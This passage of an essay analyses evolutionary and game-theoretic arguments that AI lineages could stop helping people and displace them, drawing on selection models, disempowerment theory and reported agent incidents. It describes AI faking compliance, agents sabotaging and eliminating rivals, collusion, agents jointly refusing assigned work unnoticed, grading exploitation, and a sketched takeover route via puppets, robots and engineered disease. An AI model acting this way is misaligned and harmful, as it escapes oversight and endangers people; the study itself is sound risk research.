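Suppose a lineage spends 10% of its resources on improving public health. Healthier people build more data centres, which lets every lineage grow 15% faster. The helpful lineage gains overall, because 0.9 × 1.15 is about 1.04. But its rivals get the same 15% without spending anything on public health, so it shrinks by 10% relative to them in every generation. After 22 generations, its size relative to a rival has fallen to about a tenth of what it was, even though it grew the whole time.

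Help that goes only to aligned instances can reverse this. Suppose that people always recognise aligned instances, that no lineage can restore itself, and that one shock occurs in 50 generations. A lineage with no aligned instances dies out in the shock. If every instance is aligned, people restore them all, but alignment has cut the lineage's size by 10% in each of the other 49 generations. If 20% are aligned, the lineage loses the other 80% in the shock, but alignment has cut its size by only 2% per generation, and it ends up about 13 times as large as the fully aligned one.

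Here, alignment insures a lineage against a shock. Brennan and colleagues compare this to an investor spreading money across several assets. No instance has to care about people or plan for the shock, because lineages without the insurance disappear.

### How much alignment selection favours

When people restore instances after shocks but give no other rewards, the aligned share that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

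*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h_A*/*h_H*)/*r*,

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The symbols have the following meanings.

- *p* is the probability of a shock in each generation.
- *c* is the cost of alignment as a share of an instance's normal yield, which is the number of new instances its resources can pay for in a generation without a shock.
- *s* is targeting accuracy, the probability that people restore an aligned instance. They restore a self-directed instance with probability 1 − *s*.
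- *r* equals 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- *h_H* is human restoration capacity, the number of descendants an instance gains after a shock if people restore it.
- *h_A* is the lineage's own restoration capacity, the number of descendants each instance leaves after a shock without human help.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of alignment as insurance. The formula subtracts one amount for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake and another for the lineage's ability to restore itself. If shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces normal yield by 10%, selection favours the following shares.

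| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, as a share of human capacity | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 7.75% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | about 6.3% or more | 0% |

Even in the best case, four-fifths of the lineage's activity is self-directed. If accuracy falls below about 85.5%, selection favours no alignment at all, even in a lineage that relies entirely on people for repairs.

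In the last row, which matters most for premise 5, alignment disappears while people still have about 16 times the lineage's own repair capacity. With perfect targeting, it disappears at about 20%, when people still have five times as much. The incentive to help can therefore vanish in this model while most of the dependence remains, whereas Butler assumed that machines would stay kind for as long as they depended on people.

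Greater reliability also weakens selection for alignment. At 90% accuracy, if engineers halved the frequency of shocks from one generation in 50 to one in 100, the favoured share would fall from 7.75% to zero, because the benefits of insurance against shocks would no longer outweigh its drawbacks.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody knows the value of *p*. Lo and Zhao point out that there is no record of failures severe enough to eliminate every instance that people don't restore. With generations of three months to a year, a 2% chance per generation means one such failure every 12 to 50 years on average. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and the percentages in the table are best read the same way.

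The formula also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so some can be aligned while others are not. But copies of one model may all do the same thing in the same situation. Lo and Zhao work out this case separately. A lineage that always acts as one can't spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With the example's costs and shocks, and no self-repair, selection favours full alignment only if targeting is at least about 99.4% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the favoured share is zero, compared with 7.75% when instances choose independently.

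Real systems probably fall between these extremes, since copies of a model work for different users on different tasks. But people would have trouble restoring only the helpful copies, because all the copies run on the same weights. A company recovering from a failure would normally bring back the whole service.

### Rewards in normal times

People don't have to wait for a disaster to favour AI systems that help them. They can also reward aligned instances in normal times with data, hardware or money. If *B* is the reward as a share of normal yield, selection favours full alignment when

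*r* × *B* ≥ *c*.

At 90% accuracy, *r* is 0.8, so a reward of at least 12.5% of normal yield offsets the 10% loss. Smaller rewards also help. With no self-repair, a 5% reward raises the favoured share from 7.75% to about 21%, and a 10% reward raises it to about 89%.

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness, so accurate rewards could favour helping people even though kin selection would not.

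Once rewards make up for the disadvantage of being aligned, aligned instances do better in normal times as well as after shocks, so a lineage would become fully aligned even if it needed no help with repairs. This is the model's best result for people, because they don't need to be indispensable as long as they own something that AI systems can use to reproduce and give it to the aligned ones.

The rewards could become hard to fund because they are a share of what AI systems produce. At 90% accuracy, nine in ten aligned instances would receive 12.5%, so people would pay out 11.25% of total AI yield. That is slightly more than the 10% the instances spend on helping, so it makes sense only if the help is worth more to people than the resources used to provide it. If AI systems eventually produced ten times as much as people did, the rewards would exceed everything people produced. People could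 not then pay the rewards from their own work, though they might still own enough land, data centres or shares in AI companies to do so.

### How dependence erodes

Without such rewards, alignment lasts only while lineages need human repairs and people direct those repairs accurately. Lo and Zhao examine three ways this could fail.

A lineage could devote some of its yield to repairing itself. At 90% accuracy, and with aligned instances giving up 10% of their yield, each 1% of the lineage's yield devoted to helping people brings extra restoration equal to 8% of human capacity. If devoting the same 1% to self-repair would produce more than 8%, selection favours self-repair instead. The lineage switches abruptly at this threshold. Just below it, 7.75% of instances are aligned, which uses 0.775% of the lineage's yield. Just above it, the lineage devotes the same 0.775% to self-repair and nothing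 to helping people. The model takes the productivity of self-repair as given, so it can't be used to predict when AI systems might cross the threshold.

Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology, because people must divide a limited repair capacity among more instances. Suppose self-repair starts at 1% of human capacity per instance. The favoured share is then about 6.5%, and it falls to zero when AI numbers have grown about 6.3 times. If the numbers doubled every year, this would take less than three years.

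This process can reverse if the AI population can't keep growing without human repairs. Shocks then shrink the population, each survivor gets a larger share of human help, and alignment can return. But the AIs may need only a little self-repair to keep growing in number without human repairs. A population that grew by 50% in each normal generation could fall to a thousandth of its size in a shock and recover in about 17 generations, well before the next shock was likely.

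The severity of the dilution depends on the kind of repair. Replacing burnt-out chips takes parts and labour for each machine, but one software patch can serve every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as a limited resource when they study dilution, but elsewhere they treat it as something every instance can share.

People may also leave the work of judging AI systems to others. In the model, some people take the trouble to direct their help accurately and others help at random. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, the careful people are worse off because only they make the effort, and selection among people gradually eliminates them. In the running example, if careful people are 90% accurate, selection favours any alignment only when more than about 89% of the population is careful.

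Carefulness can persist if careful people get enough of the benefit themselves, for example because an AI system serves its supporters first. Even then, it spreads only if enough people are already careful for their vigilance to produce alignment worth the effort, and otherwise it dies out.

This is the least realistic of the three mechanisms, because it treats vigilance as an inherited trait that changes over human generations. Free-riding is a problem, but people often solve it through institutions. Most of us never test our food for bacteria, because our taxes pay inspectors to do it. A public body that judged AI systems would not need 89% of the population to be vigilant, but it would have to remain accurate and independent of the companies it assessed.

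### Penalties and what follows them

While people still control which AI systems run, they can penalise self-directed behaviour directly. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system: those that ignore the penalty, comply, fake compliance or escape human control. In their example, complying reduces yield by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten.

Selection favours real compliance only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the offspring of a system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. If the penalty is smaller, systems that ignore it do better. If it is larger, systems that fake compliance do better, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never punish the fakers. The upper limit comes from assuming that fakers always succeed. If evaluators caught some of them, heavier penalties could work.

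Alignment produced by penalties may fade once the penalties end. If people then help at random and give no rewards, a 5% disadvantage per AI generation is enough to shrink a fully aligned lineage, relative to a self-directed one, to about 8% of its former size in 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline is much slower if people keep directing repairs accurately. In simulations with targeted repairs, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 AI generations, although selection was pushing it towards values between 20% and 48%. The share took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to those values.

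A slow decline gives people time to respond, but it could also mislead them, because they might watch AI systems behave well for a generation and conclude that this would last. Systems that redesigned themselves might also change much faster than these simulations suggest, as Lo and Zhao showed with their other model.

Enforcing penalties also requires people who can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that keeping this independence lowers people's reproductive success but protects them when AI systems fail. If it lowered reproductive success by 30% and such a failure occurred in one human generation in ten, selection would favour independence in only a third of people. As AI became more reliable, fewer people would keep the skills needed to control it. Here too, governments or companies could pay for these skills without waiting for selection to favour them.

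### Whether people would survive

Selection may favour some alignment but too little to keep people alive. In the model, the human population's growth rate is

*g* + *E* × [*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*],

where *g* is its growth rate without AI, *f* is the aligned share, *b* is the benefit of aligned activity and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

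When exposure is high, *g* matters little and survival depends on the expression in brackets. At an aligned share of 7.75%, each unit of aligned activity would have to do about 12 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm for the two to balance. At 1.6%, it would have to do about 60 times as much. If the harm outweighs the good at high exposure and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

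To see how often selection would favour enough alignment, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming no self-repair, no rewards and no limit on exposure. The favoured share was sufficient in only 2.4% of them. When shocks were frequent, targeting was accurate, and costs and the required share were low, it was sufficient in 99.7%. Adding a reward of 20% of yield to the original ranges raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. These results suggest that rewards matter a lot, but they are not probabilities of human survival, because the ranges are only illustrative.

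Luck can matter too. In another set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI instances, so human growth and AI alignment reinforced each other. All 1,000 runs began with the same conditions but had different random shocks. In 52% of them, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, five early shocks slowed the AI population enough for the human population and alignment to rise in time. In a run with only one early shock, AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero.

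The outcome is different if AI systems can't repair themselves at all. If self-directed AI activity shrinks the human population, fewer people are left to restore AI instances, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. As AI becomes scarcer, it does less harm and people start to recover. In one simulation, the favoured share was 20%, below the 32% people needed, but the AI population collapsed before people died out. It grew again once people were numerous.

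Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't shrink to zero in this case, but their proof is less reassuring than it seems. It assumes that a population can recover from any size, however small, whereas a few hundred scattered survivors might not. It also assumes a limit on how much harm AI can do in each human generation, which excludes a sudden attack or accident that kills everyone, even if the AI systems died out soon afterwards.

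### Where the harm comes from

The weakest part of the model is *d*, the harm from self-directed activity. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity reduces human population growth, rather than deriving *d* from anything AI systems do, such as taking land or electricity. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

The assumption is questionable because a self-directed instance is one that reinvests everything it earns, and it may have earned the money by selling people something they wanted. A company that puts all its profits into expansion doesn't harm its customers by doing so, and a self-directed AI system that designed cheap medicines could save many lives. If ordinary trade with AI systems did people more good than harm, *d* would be negative and people could survive without any alignment in the model's sense.

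However, trade protects people only while they are important customers. If AI systems traded mostly with one another, they could earn money without doing anything for people, and they might compete with people for energy and land. The harm Lo and Zhao assume is more plausible in such an economy, but it still needs a separate explanation.

Their results are therefore better evidence about premise 5 than about premise 6. They show how selection could stop favouring AIs that help people as dependence weakens. The decline of the human population follows from the assumption that AI systems harm people if they don't help them.

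The model also leaves out some ways AI depends on people. An instance's yield in normal times does not depend on the number of people, as if chips and electricity would still be produced without them. If people still had to make these, a shrinking human population would slow AI growth between shocks as well as after them. AI's dependence on people would then protect them more, but only until machines could do this work.

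Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic, but the model includes mutual benefit and governance from the outset and identifies conditions under which coexistence is stable. In simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination or leave the partners with little benefit. The model supports the idea that a good arrangement could last, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether the behaviour that sustains it would survive selection.

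### People and AI as one evolving unit

In all these models, people and AI reproduce separately. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers what would happen if they reproduced together. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Rainey argues that a person and an AI system could likewise become parts of a single unit on which selection acts.

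For this to happen, the human-AI pairs would have to meet Lewontin's three conditions, including heredity. Children already resemble their parents, but they would also need to inherit their parents' AI. Rainey suggests that a law would be enough if it required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto their children's devices. The AI would not need to be able to copy itself. Selection would then favour pairs that worked well together, and the partners might come to depend on each other so heavily that the law was no longer needed.

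Rainey supports this with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put mixtures of red and green cells of the same strain into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells took over everywhere because they grew slightly faster. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, this selection on whole communities stopped the green cells from displacing the red, and both colours were still present after 35 rounds.

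This is good evidence that selection on pairs can restrain a partner that would otherwise take over. But the selection worked because the researchers discarded half of the communities every two days. Thirty-five human generations would take about 900 to 1,000 years. The AI in each pair could change much faster, but if it changed completely within one person's lifetime, children would inherit little of what had made their parents' pair successful.

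The AI would also have to pass mainly from parents to children. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, because mixing two parents' versions could create conflict. A company can now update the software on a billion phones overnight, which would erase most of the inherited differences between families. An AI system that could also spread to strangers would gain less from its owner having children, and its interests might diverge from the family's. Governments or religious groups could also alter what children inherited, and Rainey worries that they would use this to influence behaviour.

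Even if everything worked, selection would favour pairs that left more descendants, which is not the same as making people happy. An AI system that persuaded its owner to have six children would be favoured whether or not the owner wanted them.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes three ways AI could become involved in human evolution. A central AI system that never reproduced could influence which people had children, but this alone would not create units that reproduced. AI lineages that copied themselves could form partnerships with people, though they might develop conflicting interests and need policing. Children could also inherit AI systems as part of their upbringing, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for a new kind of individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*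 (2026), the paper sets out the conditions for such a change without predicting that it will happen.

Something that begins inside an organism can also come to harm it. Rainey's example is a facial cancer in Tasmanian devils, which began as cells in one animal and now spreads between animals as its own lineage. This is closer to the scenario in which AI escapes human control, and evolutionary theory does not guarantee the outcome in which AIs help people.

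Businesses may be a more realistic starting point than families because they can multiply within years. At present they compete but don't usually reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit staff around it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the companies that produced the most descendants. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

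This possibility is an alternative to premise 5 because AI would still need people, but it may not be much better for them. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus, even though the cell can't do without them. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, and that having created AI would not protect them. The unit would still need people, but only for whatever kept it reproducing, and it could replace any particular person who didn't fit.

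## From no longer needing people to removing them

A lineage that could do without people might still leave them alone. People have no use for most species of beetle, but they rarely set out to exterminate one. Premise 6, that independent lineages displace or remove people, therefore also depends on other conditions. AI systems and people would have to compete for something, such as energy, land or computing power. The systems would have to keep themselves running without human labour and overcome people who resisted. They would also have to intend to remove people, or harm them as a by-product of doing something else, as people have wiped out some beetles by clearing the forests they lived in.

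### Competing for the same resources

AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries more than 10,000 times the energy people use, as Quanta Magazine's *An Early Step on the Long, Strange Road to Photosynthesis* (2026) notes. If AI systems used as much energy as humanity does today and doubled their use every three years, they would need all of that sunlight after about 13 doublings, or about 40 years. Such growth isn't guaranteed, and governments could limit it. But without limits, lineages that kept growing would outnumber those that stopped.

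Competition can be settled without a fight. *Serious Games* suggests studying conflicts between humans and AI as a war of attrition, a model in which two rivals both suffer losses until one gives up and the other takes the resource. Suppose a river's water is worth 10 units to each side, and each month of dispute people lose 2 units and AI systems lose 1. Winning is worthwhile for people only if it takes less than five months, and for the AI systems if it takes less than ten. If both sides know this, people may concede at once and nobody gets hurt. Repeated contests might even produce lasting agreements. But while people could give up building sites many times, they could not survive giving up all their farmland or fresh water.

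AI agents have already fought over resources on a small scale. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave several Mythos 5 agents maths problems to solve but accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited allowance of calls to other software. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, agents then eliminated others that shared their resources while trying to avoid being eliminated themselves. The report adds that Anthropic did not explain how the agents did this.

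Nobody had bred these agents to fight, so the incident counts against Boudry's claim that self-preservation requires deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. A task and a shortage seem to have been enough to produce it. However, Anthropic classes the behaviour as destructive action in pursuit of a goal set by people. The agents may have protected themselves only to finish the maths, roughly as Russell predicted in his line about fetching coffee. Their targets were programs, which people can restart, so the incident provides little evidence about whether they would harm a person. It was also not a case of evolution, because nothing was inherited.

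Anthropic created a similar conflict on purpose for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. But 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never reached a settlement.

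So agents can fight over resources without hostility, and they can make peace when they understand why they are in conflict. This is mildly encouraging, but these agents had roughly equal power and could all damage each other. People would not be in that position if AI systems had become much more powerful than humans.

### Harm without intent

Cyanobacteria are an extreme example of harm without intent. About 2.4 billion years ago, these bacteria, which use sunlight to split water, released so much oxygen as waste that it built up in the atmosphere. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time, which died or survived only in places without it, such as deep mud. AI lineages might likewise take over farmland or pollute water because this helped them grow, even if they had no concept of a person.

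The example is good evidence that intent is unnecessary, but weaker evidence about whether people would let the harm continue. Oxygen built up over millions of years, and microbes could not organise against it. When scientists found that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed within about fifteen years to phase them out. They succeeded because they could give orders to the companies that made the chemicals. Harm as a by-product would therefore remove people only if they could no longer stop its cause. AI systems would need power over people in this case too, even though they would not need to want people gone.

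Developers may overlook this kind of harm if they look only for bad intentions. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic's analysis of misalignment for concentrating on damage that AI causes on purpose. Zvi points out that most of the harm in the events leading up to the attack on Hugging Face was incidental, including the corruption of part of OpenAI's training process. Anthropic's approach makes sense for sabotage, where investigators can search a model's reasoning for signs of a plan. It would be much less useful against a lineage that harmed people by growing, because it would have no plan to harm them.

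### Running power stations and chip factories

AI systems depend on a long chain of physical work, from mining and chip making to repairing power lines. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that AI would need its own robots, power and chip factories to rule a world without people. But it points out that an AI could rule over people without any of these, or could kill everyone and then stop functioning.

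A system that planned ahead would have good reason to avoid that last outcome and wait until it could survive alone. Selection does not plan ahead, so a lineage could spread for years by using up something that both it and people needed, even if this eventually destroyed them both. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better if the AI plans ahead than if it is shaped only by selection.

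The essay sketches how an AI might become self-sufficient without superintelligence or microscopic robots. The AI gains control of one country through human puppets, builds robots that build more robots, and then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The essay estimates that construction might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It also says that the AI would be most vulnerable during this time, and that an industrial base comparable in size to the world economy would be hard to hide.

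A year seems optimistic. People usually need several years to build one advanced chip factory, which then relies on a huge network of suppliers. But a lineage would not need new chips immediately. If a fifth of its remaining chips failed each year without replacement, about 33% would still work after five years and 11% after ten. That would give it some time to learn to make replacements, if it could keep the electricity on. Power is the more urgent problem, because grids need constant maintenance and a single storm can cut off a data centre.

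Secret construction may also be unnecessary. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, factories and power stations openly, and might eventually make the whole chain independent of human labour without anyone intending it. A search for hidden construction would then find nothing. People would have to make sure they could still shut down the machinery even though they no longer operated it.

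*Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots that evolved could do significant harm with only the intelligence of animals, and that their numbers and cooperation might be decisive, as with ants and wasps. Robots could become able to harm people well before they could replace them, because a swarm that could overrun a city might still be unable to make a computer chip.

### Losing influence gradually

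People might also lose control without any attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could fill more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses in one area would lead to losses in another. For example, people who earned less would have less political influence, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be reluctant to regulate them.

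Each step from no longer needing people to removing them could be legal and even voluntary. If a household can afford 30 cents for a unit of electricity and an AI company can earn a dollar from it, the company can outbid the household. The household might be better off if it owned shares in the company. Otherwise, it would have to use less electricity. The same could happen with land and water. In this example, the AI systems don't have to dislike people or coordinate with each other.

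Butler compared people to horses, whose number in the United States fell by more than 80% between the 1910s and 1960 as engines took over their work. The number fell because owners stopped breeding animals that cost more to feed than they earned, not because anyone wanted to get rid of horses. People are in a better position because they decide for themselves whether to have children, at least as long as they can afford to raise them.

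Retired people are a more hopeful comparison. They do little paid work, but in many countries they have pensions, property, good medical care and a lot of political influence. However, having parents and expecting to grow old themselves gives younger people reasons to be generous, and AI systems would have neither reason. Pensioners' rights also depend on courts and police forces that people run. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if AI systems take over those institutions too, because people would then have no independent way to enforce their rights.

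People could lose their influence without being removed. They could live comfortably for centuries under systems that looked after them, but would have little recourse if those systems stopped doing so. *Instrumental succession*, which also describes a gradual transfer of agency to AI, is more optimistic. It does not rule out a takeover, but argues that the process could lead to closer collaboration, or even a merger of human and AI interests, if people guide it in its early and middle stages. That timing also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since people have the most influence while institutions still need them.

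### Parasites, predators and mammoths

Boudry finds it very implausible that escaped AI systems would wipe people out, even if they did a lot of damage, because in other kinds of evolution, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

The usual reason is that parasites and predators depend on their victims. Suppose each person with a disease would infect three others if everyone were susceptible. Once two-thirds of the population are immune or dead, each case infects only one other person on average, and the outbreak stops growing. Similarly, predators that eat only one kind of prey starve when it becomes scarce.

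This protection disappears when the attacker has another way to survive. A skin fungus has driven dozens of frog species to extinction, partly because hardier species carry it without dying, so it doesn't run out of hosts when one species becomes rare. A lineage with its own power stations and factories would similarly lose nothing it needed as the human population shrank. Boudry's comparison is a good reason to expect people to survive while AI systems depend on them, but it gives little reassurance about premise 6, which concerns what happens after premise 5 has come true.

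Boudry mentions an important exception himself. Our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They could keep hunting an animal after it became rare because they had other food. They also didn't have to hunt very intensively. If a population of mammoths grew by 5% a year and hunters then killed 7% of it, the population would halve in about 29 years and fall to a thousandth of its size in about 290. The hunters didn't have to want this, and might have noticed only that mammoths were harder to find than in their grandparents' day.

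Boudry thinks the exception does not apply to AI, because the extinctions resulted from a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and large, dumb animals, whereas escaped AI systems would also have to compete with friendly ones. This is a real difference, since no other species as clever as humans defended the mammoths. Boudry's objection therefore relies less on parasites and predators than on people having capable AI defenders.

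### How well defenders would do

Boudry's other precedent is the arms race between malware writers and security defenders, but the stakes there have never been as high as they would be in a conflict with independent AI. Most criminals who write malware want money, so they need banks, electricity and the internet to keep working. An AI lineage that no longer needed people would not have that reason for restraint.

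Defenders can also recover from a successful malware attack, but humanity could not recover from extinction. If each year of an arms race carried a 1% chance of permanent defeat, the chance of defeat within 50 years would be about 39%. Nobody knows the real figure, and it might be far lower or fall as defences improve. But a long stalemate is reassuring only if the yearly risk is very small.

Boudry thinks a rogue AI could win permanently only through a "fast takeoff", in which it improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. Gradual disempowerment is a slower alternative. If people came to rely on AI systems for security, policing and repairs, a rogue lineage might win by gaining influence over those systems, without any sudden jump in ability.

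People have a big advantage at present because they control nearly all the world's computing power and could devote far more of it to defence than escaped systems could obtain. But the defending systems would have to notice attacks and act on them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. This suggests that ordinary AI systems will not protect people unless someone gives them that job. The incident does not show that guards would fail, because these agents were not acting as guards.

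Human supervisors miss things too. Zvi notes that Anthropic unintentionally left AI systems with internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation. The systems hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that AI defenders are getting harder to fool. Anthropic had agents make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agents weren't warned, but they could detect the liar by comparing the reports. As the source lied more often, the accuracy of two Sonnet models on one task fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A real attacker might be much harder to catch, since it could adapt its lies or corrupt several sources.

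### Whether competing AI systems could act together

A deliberate attack on humanity would probably require many AI systems to cooperate, unless one was strong enough to act alone. This is a problem for the scenario because premise 3 assumes that the systems compete. Suppose 20 lineages would each gain 10 units if people lost control, but whichever lineage attacked would lose 30 in doing so. The lineages would gain 200 units in total, yet none would have reason to attack alone. Any of them might also do better by warning people in return for a reward. If each lineage independently had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that none did would be 36% with 20 lineages and 0.6% with 100.

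The calculation is too optimistic if the lineages don't decide independently. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often made the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of the code exactly the same name. In a simulated market, between three and eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny. If a hundred agents ran on one model, the chance that at least one would break ranks might be close to the chance for a single agent.

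Similar agents do not always act in their common interest, though. In a repeated game, agents that could communicate all betrayed each other at the same moment, even though they would have done better by cooperating. In one run of another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted only 117. A population of near-identical AI copies could therefore be good at acting simultaneously but bad at carrying out a complicated plan.

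Selection needs variety to work, so a more varied population fits premise 3 better, but variety also makes it harder for the population's members to organise the removal of people. The scenario is still consistent, because selection could eventually leave a single lineage with so many copies that it needed no allies, or systems could differ in how they spread but agree on how to treat people. Varied lineages could also keep harming people as a by-product, which requires no agreement.

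Agents can also act together without competing. In another case from Anthropic's report, several agents were assigned to find training data that would make models misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then joined it in refusing to continue. According to 凤凰网, a human supervisor discovered this three days later, after noticing slow progress. Although many people would sympathise with the agents' objection, Anthropic found the episode worrying and said that such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. An objection to being shut down might spread among agents just as easily in the same way.

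### Christiano's warning of a takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

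This resembles the problem of flawed evaluation in Harris's model, but it does not require competing lineages or Darwinian selection, because one model could learn to game its grading during a single training run. Three years would also be a short time for evolution among trained models. If developers replaced them every three months to a year, there would be three to twelve generations, and a trait with a 10% advantage would spread from 1% of the population to at most about 3%. Agent programs could evolve much faster, but Christiano's argument does not depend on that either. The warning is therefore a reason to worry about AI taking control soon, but not evidence for the evolutionary explanation.

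An AI system might take over without removing people. If its only goal was high scores, it might seize control of the grading so that nobody could lower them. It might then ignore people, or treat anyone who could switch it off as a threat. Its choice would depend on how secure it judged its control to be and whether it still needed people to keep its computers running.
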